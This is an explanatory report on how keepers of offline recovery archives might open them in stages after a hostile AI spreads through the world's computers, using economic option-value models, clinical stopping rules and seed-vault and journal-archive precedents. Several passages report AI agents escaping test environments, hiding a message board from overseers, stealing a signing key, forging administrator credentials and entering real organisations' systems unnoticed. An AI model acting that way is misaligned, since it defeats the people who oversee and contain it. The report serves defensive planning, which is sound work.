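# Opening recovery archives in stages and in part

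## Recovery archives and the decision to open one

A recovery archive is a sealed, offline store of known-good software, hardware and instructions for rebuilding computing after a disaster. The hardest disaster to plan for is one in which a hostile AI system has spread through the world's computers and may still be running on them. Nobody could then assume that an ordinary machine does what its owner tells it to, and the archive might hold the only working software that the AI has never touched. The archive's keepers have to decide whether and when to open it. They can open everything at once, release some of the contents while the rest stays sealed (a partial opening), or plan a series of partial openings and decide after each one whether to continue (a staged opening).

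The closest public equivalent of such an archive is probably the Arctic Code Vault, launched in 2020 by GitHub, a site where programmers keep much of the world's open-source code. A page from Brown University describes the vault as a copy of a significant portion of the site's repositories, stored in an abandoned coal mine on Svalbard. GitHub meant it for future generations. A society that had just lost trust in its computers would also need a machine to turn the source code into running programs, and some reason to trust that machine.

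### What an archive holds and who can open it

Most of the store would consist of software images, which are complete, ready-to-install copies of a system's software. With an image, a technician can turn a blank machine into a working computer without fetching anything from a network. The store would also hold printed instructions, as well as computers and parts that left the factory before the trouble began.

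The archive would also hold verification tools, meaning the hashes, public keys, checking programs and instructions that test software without supplying it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file in practice changes the hash, so a technician who has the original hash on paper can check a copy by computing its hash and comparing the two. A match means that the copy is identical to the file the original hash came from, but not that the original was sound. If somebody had secretly altered the file before sealing (an example of contamination), the hashes would still match.

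A digital signature also lets people check who vouched for the file. The publisher computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature and file belong together. This check is reliable only while the private key stays secret, because an intruder who steals it can sign any file as the publisher.

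One person with the power to open the archive could make a mistake, take a bribe or obey a forged message. The usual remedy is a quorum, which requires k of n key-holders to agree. A key-holder is a person or body whose consent or key share counts towards opening. With k = 5 and n = 9, four dishonest key-holders can't open the archive by themselves, and it can still be opened if four are missing. The keepers might be governments, universities or private foundations, preferably in several countries. They can enforce the quorum by ordinary procedure or by secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it.

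### What opening can cost

The National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018) records a workshop on recovery. In the opening talk, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described a successful recovery as one that regains a system's availability, integrity and confidentiality. Opening an archive near an active adversary can compromise any of the three.

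Opening an archive can put the copy itself at risk. If the machine used to read it is compromised, the AI may be able to erase or alter the copy. Erasure would at least be obvious, but an altered copy could go out to thousands of sites before anybody compared hashes.

The contents may also leak. An adversary that reads the images learns what the rebuilt systems will run and can search for flaws before anyone installs them. Lampson observed that secrets cannot be taken back once they are public, so a leak is permanent, whereas a damaged copy can be replaced if others survive. He also said it is difficult to make restored software both safe and current. This difficulty is inherent in an archive, because the longer the images have been in the vault, the more certain the keepers can be that a recent AI never touched them, but the more flaws other people will have found in them.

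Technicians may also install a sound archive on compromised machines, or connect it to a network where the AI is still at work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of how AI agents escaped their test environment that summer, describes a small real case. The agents took over an internal service that supplies software packages to other machines and turned it into a message board for one another. By 4 July they had overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI's security team closed a known route of attack, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. The company then resumed its tests. By 8 July agents had found another way to the internet through the rebuilt service and had set up a new message board on it. On 13 July they got hold of the service's signing key and forged administrator credentials.

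This case is limited evidence, since it involved one service at one company and OpenAI itself restarted the evaluations that the agents came from. It did so because the people handling the incident didn't know about the message board, and responders elsewhere can have similar gaps in their knowledge. The team repaired the damage it could see, and the clean copy lasted a few days at most. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has reported something similar about criminals who attack with AI tools. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), the agency found that victims who failed to clean up fully were attacked again within days, and more deeply.

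### What waiting costs

Keeping the archive shut avoids these losses but leaves people without systems they can trust. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered what would happen if governments shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI. Industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions all rely on the internet, and the harm would depend on which of them failed and for how long. A general loss of trustworthy computing would presumably be worse, since it would also affect machines that work without a network. The harm also grows over time. Hospitals can fall back on paper for a while, but supplies run down and staff become exhausted.

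Waiting makes the opening safer only if somebody is meanwhile removing the AI, or at least pushing it back. Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. They would probably need computers they trust to do this and to confirm that they had finished. If the only such computers are in the archive, a rule of "open when the AI is gone" could keep the archive shut permanently.

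### Why one decision is too blunt

Suppose the key-holders get a single vote on opening everything. A simple model, with invented numbers, brings out the difficulty. Measure all costs in days without working systems. Let *t* be the day of opening, *p(t)* the probability that the AI can still spoil an opening on that day, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected cost is then

*t* + *p(t)* × *L*

The first term grows with each day of delay, and the second shrinks if the danger is falling. Suppose that *p* starts at 80% and halves every 30 days, and that losing the archive is as bad as another 100 days without systems. In expectation, opening at once is as bad as 80 days without systems, and opening on day 90 is as bad as 100. The best date is about day 27, which is as bad as about 70 days. Even that is a poor result, because people go without systems for almost four weeks and the key-holders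 then take a 43% chance of losing the archive.

The key-holders should wait longer if the archive is harder to replace. With a loss equal to 1,000 days, they should wait until about day 126, when the risk has fallen to about 4%. Everybody then goes without the whole archive for longer, including any parts whose loss would hardly matter, because the key-holders can't treat those parts differently in a single vote.

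The key-holders also wouldn't know *p(t)*. If the loss is again 100 days and the danger really halves every 90 days, but they believe it halves every 30, they open on day 27 facing a 65% risk that they take for 43%. Under the model, they should have opened on the first day, because each day of waiting uses up a full day and lowers the expected loss by less than that. Oddly, a slower decline in the danger is a reason to open sooner, and the right choice depends heavily on a rate that nobody can measure well in the middle of a crisis. With a single vote, the best evidence about whether the archive can survive exposure comes from exposing all of it. An early step that yields such evidence and leaves the rest of the decision open has what economists call option value.

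### How real the threat is

Nobody has yet had to make this decision. The most relevant rehearsal is a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The players, who were current and former US officials and policy analysts, acted as senior members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

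Players in all four runs thought that critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care, might by then be too badly compromised to recover easily, and said they would need backups to reset it to. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network as well, so they would need a separate, trusted means of communication. They also wanted a response plan drawn up in advance, and said the United States had not thought one through. The backups the players asked for come close to a recovery archive, but the report lists them as something to build and doesn't discuss when to use them or how to protect them from agents that are still active.

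In the first turn, the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and for a week of game time they couldn't tell which was responsible. Real key-holders might face the same uncertainty, and an archive that is safe to open after a terrorist attack may be unsafe to open near a capable AI. The game isn't evidence of how likely the scenario is, because RAND wrote it and the players only responded to what they were given in a two-hour session.

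Vermeer examines three ways the United States might be able to counterattack alone, quickly and worldwide, and finds none of them reliable. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, with uncertain effects on equipment inside buildings and a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. The second is to shut down the internet, which would probably be only partly effective because the network is redundant. The third is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the others but highly speculative, and the tools might themselves escape control.

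After either an electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown, the key-holders could not count on the AI being gone when they opened the archive. A pulse could destroy so much equipment that the hardware in the vault would matter more than the software, and Vermeer notes that the AI might restore itself from its own backups. A shutdown would leave the AI on the machines it already controlled.

The events of 2026 make the starting point of these scenarios less hypothetical than when RAND wrote them. The agents in the OpenAI case went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* recounts three further incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models, during security evaluations, reached the internet and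 entered the systems of real organisations. In October CERT-In disclosed that models under test had read confidential records in live Indian systems. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that the AI companies found each intrusion and told the agency, and that none of the affected organisations had noticed. Their failure to notice is the most worrying detail for anyone who has to judge whether a machine is clean enough to receive archived software.

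None of these incidents came close to a loss of trustworthy computing on a civilizational scale. OpenAI says its incident affected no customer data and interrupted no service. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults in the November outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase, which some people had suspected AI of causing. The article also quotes a September forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's prediction, but he has an unusually close view of the systems concerned.

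### What has and has not been published

No government, company or research group appears to have published a protocol for opening a recovery archive in stages at the scale of a civilization. The preparations AI companies describe publicly are mostly for stopping agents. For example, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe incidents. A successful shutdown would stop the agents, but people would still have to rebuild.

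The published material on rebuilding is older and more general. Lampson argued that a system needs a small secure core that can restart from a clean state, check the signatures on software and log what went wrong. The record of his talk adds in a footnote that a return to minimum essential services may be an important interim step towards normal service. That footnote is closer to describing a staged opening than anything in the RAND work, but it gives no order of release, no test for moving to the next stage and no rule about who decides. The case for opening an archive in stages therefore has to rest on theory and on the practices of people who guard seed vaults, archives of scholarly journals, the root keys of the internet's naming system, and company backups kept against cyberattack.

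## What makes an opening staged, and when stages are worth their delay

If the keepers release a tenth of an archive to a group of hospitals and never consider whether to release more, the opening is partial but not staged. They have no plan to review what happens to the first tenth, and nothing that happens to it can change what they do with the rest.

A true stage needs a limit on what it exposes, an observation that might turn out badly, and a rule, set beforehand, for whether to continue, stop or reseal after each possible result. The limit is easy to get wrong. If technicians connect a disk holding the whole archive to a computer to copy one small program, they expose everything on the disk to that computer, even though they release only one program. The observation also needs to be chosen carefully, because seeing that an installed image starts reveals very little about whether somebody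 altered it.

If the key-holders stop, they release nothing more but let people keep using what they already have. If they reseal, they also call back whatever they can, close the vault and return to waiting, perhaps with a new plan. Anything that has touched an outside machine has to stay out of the vault, because it could contaminate the untouched material.

Economists who study investment make a similar distinction. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of when companies should adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions isn't automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision still to make. Key-holders who have promised to open everything by a certain date don't meet the last requirement, however many steps they take.

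### Reversible and irreversible openings

An opening is reversible if the keepers can return to the position they were in before it. Technicians come close to this when they read one copy of a disk in a shielded room, on a machine that never leaves the room. If they dislike what they find, they can destroy the machine and the copy, and the other copies are as safe as before. Publishing a file, by contrast, can't be undone. It can still be a proper stage, with a limit, an observation and a rule, but the rule can govern only what the key-holders do next.

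Most openings can be only partly reversed. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers who clear a primary forest. A secondary forest may later grow there and look much like the old one, but its ecological features are different. Similarly, when keepers rebuild a lost archive from surviving copies, the files are identical, but more people have handled them and the new seal dates from after the trouble began.

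### An example with nine key-holders

In an invented example, nine key-holders jointly control three archives at separate sites and have agreed on four stages.

| Stage | What the key-holders open | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verification tools | 3 of 9 |
| 2 | A sacrificial copy, which they expect may be lost or corrupted | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | One archive | 6 of 9 |
| 4 | A second archive | 7 of 9 |

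The third archive is the reserve, which stays sealed whatever happens in the four stages. The quorum rises because each stage puts more at risk than the one before. A quorum is not enough by itself, because five key-holders can begin stage 2 only if stage 1 ended with a result that allows them to continue.

Under one possible rule for stage 2, technicians install the sacrificial copy on the same kind of machine that stage 3 will use and watch it for 30 days. If the installed programs still match the hashes that the keepers printed before sealing, and the machines have made no unexplained connections, the key-holders may vote on stage 3. If a power failure or a broken part spoils the test, they stop and repeat it once. If a program has changed and nobody can explain why, they reseal the archive.

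### What an open choice is worth

The 30-day delay keeps people waiting for working systems. The theory of when such a delay is worthwhile comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out the same idea. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would have permanently destroyed old public forests. A planner unsure what the forests would be worth to later generations might use the average of the possible values. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the average leaves out the option to postpone the road, learn more, and then choose.

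Economists call the value of this extra knowledge quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it exactly, as the difference between two values of postponing a decision:

quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting without learning

Suppose, for example, that a successful opening gains 200 days of working systems, an opening under compromise loses 300 days, and there is a 20% chance that the machines due to receive the software are compromised. Opening at once is then worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = 100 days. Now suppose that investigators could find out for certain in 10 days whether the machines are clean. The key-holders would open only if they were, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 days. The key-holders should therefore wait. If the investigators learned nothing in those 10 days, the key-holders would open anyway and get 100 − 10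 = 90 days. The quasi-option value is the difference between 150 and 90, or 60 days.

If the investigation took 70 days instead, the quasi-option value would still be 60, but waiting would be worth only 90 in total, so the key-holders should open at once. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should commit to building only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, the information is worth 60 days of delay, so the key-holders should wait for it if the investigation takes 10 days but not if it takes 70.

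This theory supports caution only under certain conditions, which the OECD chapter lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The chapter adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. It also discusses global warming, where acting and waiting can each cause an irreversible loss. Money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science may be irreversible too. Keepers of an archive face the same conflict, since a patient's death while the hospital's computers are down is also irreversible.

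The original theory also dealt with all-or-nothing choices. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when a developer can choose any level of development between none and full. Staged opening is this sort of choice, so the key-holders can't conclude from the theory in advance that small steps are best. They have to do the calculation for the stage they are considering.

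They also have to ask whether they can learn without exposing anything. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that in their model the learning happens whether or not anybody uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms show up only in real use. If lab learning is good enough, nobody has a reason to adopt early just to learn.

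The key-holders could do a good deal of lab learning, for example by having investigators take apart infected machines or test the receiving computers with dummy files. Gans thinks such learning works best when the thing under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. An AI that can tell dummy files from real ones might ignore the dummies, so the key-holders may learn some facts about the danger only by exposing real files to it.

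### Why the rule comes before the result

Doctors who stop a clinical trial too early may act on a fluke, but if they go on too long, half the patients keep getting the worse treatment. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators had looked at the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

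Pocock then calculated how much the extra looks raise the risk of a false finding. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are in fact equally good. If an investigator repeats the test as the data come in and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to 14% with five looks and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is certain sooner or later. Investigators can keep the overall risk at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look, roughly 1.6% for five looks, but only if they decide beforehand how many times they will look.

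Pocock illustrated the point with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as though the doctors had planned five analyses. By the fifth, 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other had responded. If this had been the only analysis, the difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but it missed the stricter threshold for five analyses, and Pocock judged it "interesting but inconclusive".

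Key-holders could fool themselves in much the same way. Suppose the test of the sacrificial copy has a 70% chance of catching a compromise. An alarm goes off, the hospitals are desperate, and somebody blames a faulty machine and suggests running the test again. If the key-holders accept the first clean result in up to three independent tries, a compromised system will pass 66% of the time instead of 30%. An overcautious group can make the opposite mistake. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a single alarm is enough to reseal, ten independent checks will shut down a sound opening 65% of the time. Both groups would probably say they were following the evidence. The example therefore allows only one repeat of stage 2, and only after a fault of a kind that the rule names.

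Who reads the results also matters. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that an independent committee assess the data as they accumulate. The committee may look for a clear benefit, harm, or signs that the trial will never produce an answer. Pocock also wanted some secrecy about interim results, because investigators who see them may change their behavior. By the same reasoning, the people who judge stage 2 shouldn't be the ones whose own systems are waiting for stage 3.

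A rule can also fail by never reaching a decision. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a test that Abraham Wald proposed in 1945 and that manufacturers used to check the quality of wartime production. The inspector keeps sampling until the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses. If the truth lies between them, the sampling may go on forever. A rule for an archive therefore needs a deadline, and the key-holders have to agree beforehand what they will do if the evidence is still unclear by then.

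The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a hostile AI, unlike a tumour, could react to the stopping rule. If it knew the key-holders would proceed after 30 quiet days, it would have a good reason to stay quiet that long. The key-holders should put the rule in writing before the stage begins, perhaps with an outside witness, but they may not want to publish it.

### When a pilot stage pays for itself

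A pilot is a small stage whose main purpose is to inform a larger one, like stage 2 in the example. Whether it is worth adding depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the opening is compromised.
- *L* is the loss if the key-holders open fully under compromise.
- *s* is the chance that the pilot detects a compromise that is there.
- *k* is the loss from the pilot itself when it detects one.
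- *c* is the cost of the delay that the pilot causes.

The losses are again in days without working systems, counted from an archive that is still sealed. Without a pilot, the key-holders open fully and expect to lose *p* × *L*. With one, they pay *c* in every case. If there is a compromise and the pilot detects it, they reseal and lose only *k*. If the pilot misses it, they go on and lose *L* after all. Their expected loss is

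*c* + *p* × *s* × *k* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

The pilot is worth adding if this is smaller than *p* × *L*. Subtracting the terms that appear on both sides leaves

*c* < *p* × *s* × (*L* − *k*)

The right-hand side is the chance that the pilot catches a real compromise, multiplied by the loss the key-holders avoid when it does. With *p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.7, *L* = 300 and *k* = 20, it comes to 0.2 × 0.7 × 280 = 39.2 days, so a 30-day pilot is worth its delay but a 45-day pilot is not. This figure is the difference in expected loss between the two plans, before counting the delay. Opening without a pilot has an expected loss of 60 days. Opening with one has an expected loss of 20.8 days plus the delay, with 2.8 days from the compromises the pilot catches and 18 from those it misses.

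The formula assumes that *L* includes the pilot's loss when the pilot misses the compromise. If the sacrificial copy is an extra loss, the limit falls to 38 days, which hardly matters here but would matter more if the copy were expensive.

**False alarms.** A pilot can also sound the alarm when nothing is wrong. Let *f* be the chance of this in a sound opening and *a* the cost of each false alarm, mostly in needless waiting. The test becomes

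*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a* < *p* × *s* × (*L* − *k*)

If one sound opening in ten raises an alarm and each alarm causes a 50-day delay, false alarms add 4 days on average, and the pilot is worth running if it takes no more than 35.2 days. If three in ten do and each alarm causes a 100-day delay, false alarms add 24 days on average. The limit then drops to 15.2 days, and the 30-day pilot is no longer worth its delay.

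A more sensitive test can therefore make the pilot less valuable. Raising *s* from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 11.2 days to the pilot's value. But if the technicians get the extra sensitivity by reacting to every oddity, and *f* rises from 10% to 30% as a result, the additional false alarms subtract 16 days, at 100 days per alarm.

If a pilot detects nothing (*s* = 0), the right-hand side is zero and the pilot has no benefit. The key-holders bear the delay and the false alarms, then take the same risk as before. With no false alarms and the other numbers unchanged, a 30-day pilot is worth its delay only if *s* is above about 54%. That is demanding, because *s* could be close to zero if the AI recognises the pilot and leaves it alone.

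A clean result would also mislead them. If *s* is 0.7, a clean pilot should lower the key-holders' estimate of *p* from 20% to about 7%. Gans uses the same calculation for a regulator who sees no sign of harm after a limited release. If *s* is zero, the estimate should stay at 20%, but key-holders may find that hard to accept after a month-long test succeeds.

The technicians would at least have had some practice. In Tewari's model, practice is the whole purpose of a pilot, and a pilot is better than waiting when the skills a company builds are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture-capital firm and is writing about ordinary companies, whose pilots face no attacker. Technicians preparing to open an archive could get most of this practice from a dummy archive, without exposing anything that matters.

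The formula also assumes that the key-holders will act on an alarm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who can release an algorithm to a small group before offering it to everyone. The paper shows that the early release has value for the later decision because the developer can still release or withhold the algorithm after seeing the result. If a government will force the vault open whatever stage 2 shows, the effect is the same as setting *s* to zero, however good the detectors are. The test in the model also leaves some uncertainty, so a developer who waits for complete assurance will never release anything.

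The formula assumes that without a pilot, the key-holders would open the whole archive. If the danger is high enough, they would keep it sealed instead, and the formula then overstates the delay worth accepting. If *p* = 0.6 and a successful opening is again worth 200 days, a full opening is worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 300 = −100 days, so they wouldn't attempt one. With the pilot, they open the archive only after a clean result, and the plan is worth 17.6 days minus the delay, so a two-week pilot is barely worthwhile. The formula would have allowed a delay of 117.6 days, but 100 of those come from avoiding a full opening that the key-holders wouldn't have attempted anyway.

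Gans reaches a similar conclusion about AI adoption. In his model, a pessimistic regulator who would otherwise forbid a technology may do better to allow a little of it, even if the step is irreversible, because an uneventful first period could justify allowing more. An optimistic regulator should slow down if the step is irreversible. People who think the archive should stay shut can therefore argue for a small first release, as can people who want it open.

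After a clean first pilot has reduced *p* to about 7%, a second pilot with the same powers of detection is worth at most 14 days of delay. Delaying another 30 days would do more harm than it would prevent. The 14-day limit also assumes that the second pilot could catch what the first one missed. If both rely on the same detectors, they probably miss the same problems, which makes the second pilot worth even less delay.

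**The size of the pilot.** In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the technology that society adopts, and the damage grows in proportion to that share. If the same holds for an archive, a pilot exposing a tenth of the contents would have a 10% chance of detecting a compromise and would risk a tenth of the full loss, or 30 days. With *p* = 0.2, the longest worthwhile delay under the formula is then only 5.4 days. It peaks at 15 days, when the pilot exposes half the contents.

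The sacrificial copy in the worked example justifies a delay of 39 days because it detects 70% of compromises while risking less than 7% of the full loss. A random slice of the archive is unlikely to detect so many compromises at so little risk, so the key-holders would have to choose material whose loss they could accept but that an attacker would still target.

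## Which parts of an archive are useful alone

A partial opening helps only if people can use the part they receive without the rest. If a hospital gets a tenth of an archive and none of it runs, the key-holders have exposed that tenth without helping the hospital. How easily an archive divides depends on what it stores. Keepers have opened at least two large archives in part, one of scholarly journals and one of seeds, and the released parts worked well on their own. Software is harder to divide because most programs can't run without many others.

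### Journals, one title at a time

CLOCKSS is a non-profit archive that preserves scholarly journals and books in case they disappear from the web. Readers cannot access any of its content until its board releases it. CLOCKSS stores the content at twelve sites around the world, where machines continually check their copies against one another and repair them.

The CLOCKSS (2024) publisher agreement allows the board to release content only after a "trigger event". This occurs if the owner of all the rights consents unconditionally, or if the board finds in good faith that no publisher has offered the content for at least six consecutive months. The publisher may have closed, dropped the title or its back issues, or suffered a permanent technical failure. The board must also have tried to contact the publisher at least twice, 30 days or more before the release, and must consider anything the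 publisher says about whether the interruption is temporary.

The board then votes. A release passes if at least 75% of all members in office vote in favour and no more than two object. According to CLOCKSS (2022), the board represents 12 libraries and 12 publishers. If each has one seat, a release needs 18 votes. A vote of 18 to 2 with four members absent would pass, but a vote of 21 to 3 would fail because any three members can block a release.

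CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content*, a guide for the archive's technical staff, explains what happens next:

1. The staff query a database on one of the archive's machines to find which stored units contain the journal. A unit usually holds one volume or one year.
2. They copy those units from the machine at Stanford, because it is the one they can reach most easily.
3. They remove any article that the archive's records list as retracted or withdrawn.
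4. If the publisher supplied the files directly, they compare the files' hashes with the ones stored alongside them. They then unpack the files on a temporary server and build web pages for the articles.
5. They send the result to Stanford and the University of Edinburgh, which host it for anyone to read, and look over the finished website.
6. They update the articles' permanent identifiers, so that old links lead to the new copies.

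The work takes two to four weeks. The six-month wait is required only if the publisher hasn't consented. When the staff wrote the guide, every release had been at a publisher's request, so CLOCKSS had shown that it could open part of its archive quickly with a publisher's help, but had not yet had to do so without that help.

The checks are designed to catch accidental damage. An intruder who could alter a file on the Stanford machine could probably also alter the hash stored next to it, and nobody looking over a website would notice one changed number in a table. Keepers of a recovery archive could copy from a single site in the same way, but they would need to compare the files with hashes kept somewhere else, such as on paper in another country.

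In its first 12 years, CLOCKSS released 66 journals, containing 43,000 articles, out of more than 35,000 titles. The board decides each case separately and learns almost nothing from one release about whether to release the next journal. CLOCKSS therefore shows that partial opening can work, but it isn't an example of staged opening.

The board can also vote to take released content down. This needs another 75% majority, and three opposing votes keep the content up, unless the publisher asked for its removal. But the content carries a Creative Commons licence, so others may already have republished it, as the Internet Archive did with one of the early journals.

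Partial opening suits journals because a reader can understand most articles without the other 35,000 titles. The reader still needs a program that can display the article, so CLOCKSS converts released content to a current format. It reasonably assumes that readers have working computers, but people opening a recovery archive might not have them.

### Seeds, in three batches

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores duplicates of seed collections held elsewhere. One of its first depositors was the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), which ran a genebank near Aleppo in Syria and had 116,476 samples in the vault by 2014. The Syrian war then forced ICARDA to abandon the Aleppo site, and it used the duplicates to set up new genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco.

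ICARDA withdrew seeds from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in three batches, in September 2015, in 2017 and in the late summer of 2019. According to the vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*, staff sowed the first batch in November 2015, harvested annual cereals and legumes in 2016, and returned fresh seed of more than 20,000 samples to the vault in 2017. By the time of the last withdrawal, ICARDA had sent back 42,729 new samples, most of them grown from the withdrawn seed, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019).

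| Date | Samples withdrawn | Original samples left in the vault | New samples sent back so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 38,073 | 78,403 | 0 |
| End of 2017 | 54,354 | 24,049 | More than 20,000 |
| Late summer 2019 | 24,049 | 0 | 42,729 |
| October 2019 | 0 | 0 | 71,229 |

After ICARDA withdrew its third batch of seeds, the vault still held tens of thousands of ICARDA's samples because the early batches had produced new seed to deposit. Crop Trust's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* puts the number at almost 100,000 in 2022. Without the new seed, ICARDA's part of the vault would have been empty after the third batch.

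The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) recommends that depositors pack enough seed to grow each sample at least three times. If the sample was large enough, a grower who lost one harvest to drought could sow again from the same packet.

Taking the seeds out in batches probably didn't delay ICARDA much. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that the new genebanks had grown more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016. At 30,000 a year, growing the whole collection would take almost four years. If ICARDA had withdrawn all its seeds in 2015, most of them would have waited in Lebanon and Morocco instead of in the vault.

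Key-holders may be in a similar position. If technicians can set up only 500 computers a month, releasing equipment for 5,000 doesn't speed up the first month's work and exposes ten times as much. The technicians can also watch the first machines while they set up the others, so part of the observation period adds no delay.

The seeds didn't have to leave in any special order either. ICARDA withdrew its barley in batches of 8,007, 8,170 and 11,384 samples, and farmers and breeders could use each batch without waiting for the next. Withdrawing even a few samples can be worthwhile. The *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic genebank that manages the vault's deposits, records that NordGen withdrew three barley samples in 2014 and a Swiss institute withdrew seven rye samples in 2019, both to grow fresh seed.

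ICARDA had two advantages that key-holders would lack. It owned the seeds, and the deposit agreement allows an owner to withdraw any or all of its boxes at any time by written notice. The ministry then has a year to return them, and may not pass them to anyone else unless the owner tells it to. ICARDA could therefore choose the size and date of each batch without winning a vote. (CLOCKSS has nearly the opposite rule. Its publishers can get copies of their content but can't normally withdraw it.)

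ICARDA also had no enemy waiting for the seeds to leave the vault. The seeds it withdrew in 2015 and 2017 germinated well, which was good evidence that the remaining boxes were sound, since faults in cooling or packing don't depend on how valuable a box is. A hostile AI, however, might wait to act until a more valuable box comes out.

### Replacing what a stage uses up

Technicians can copy a recovery archive's software images without using them up, just as CLOCKSS keeps its own copy of a journal it releases. But each clean computer they take out leaves one fewer in reserve, as each box ICARDA withdrew left one fewer in the seed vault. Key-holders who count only the software could reach the last stage with every image intact but no trusted computer to install them on.

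The early stages should therefore help produce whatever the later ones will use up. Suppose the vault holds 300 clean computers and each of three stages needs 100 of them. Without replacements, the vault is empty after the third stage. If the first 100 go to a workshop that can assemble and check 40 new computers before the second stage and another 40 before the third, 80 are left at the end. The workshop may not be the most urgent user, so some people would have to wait longer to make this reserve possible.

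Replacements can be contaminated. Stray pollen can alter a seed variety, so growers isolate crops that cross-pollinate. Copying an image takes minutes, while regrowing seed takes a season, but the copy is only as trustworthy as the machine that made it. ICARDA could put new seed back in the same vault because everyone knew which boxes were new and nothing could spread between sealed packets. Keepers of a recovery archive would need a separate vault for new copies and new computers.

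### Why software is harder to divide

A hospital's records program needs a database. The database needs system libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. The libraries need an operating system, and the operating system needs drivers, which are programs written for the particular disks and screens in the machine. If any of these is missing, the records program probably won't start.

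In programming, a component's dependencies are the other components it needs. Its dependency closure consists of the component, its direct dependencies, everything those need, and so on until there is nothing new to add. A release can work by itself only if it contains the full closure of at least one program that people want to use.

An invented archive of 70 software components shows why this matters. Twelve form the starting set, just enough to start a machine. Another 28 form a common base that every ordinary program uses. The remaining 30 make up a program for controlling water pumps (6 components), a hospital records program (10), a payroll program (9), and a database (5) that the records and payroll programs both need.

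| First release | Components exposed | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set alone | 12 | 17% |
| Water pumps | 46 | 66% |
| Payroll | 54 | 77% |
| Hospital records | 55 | 79% |

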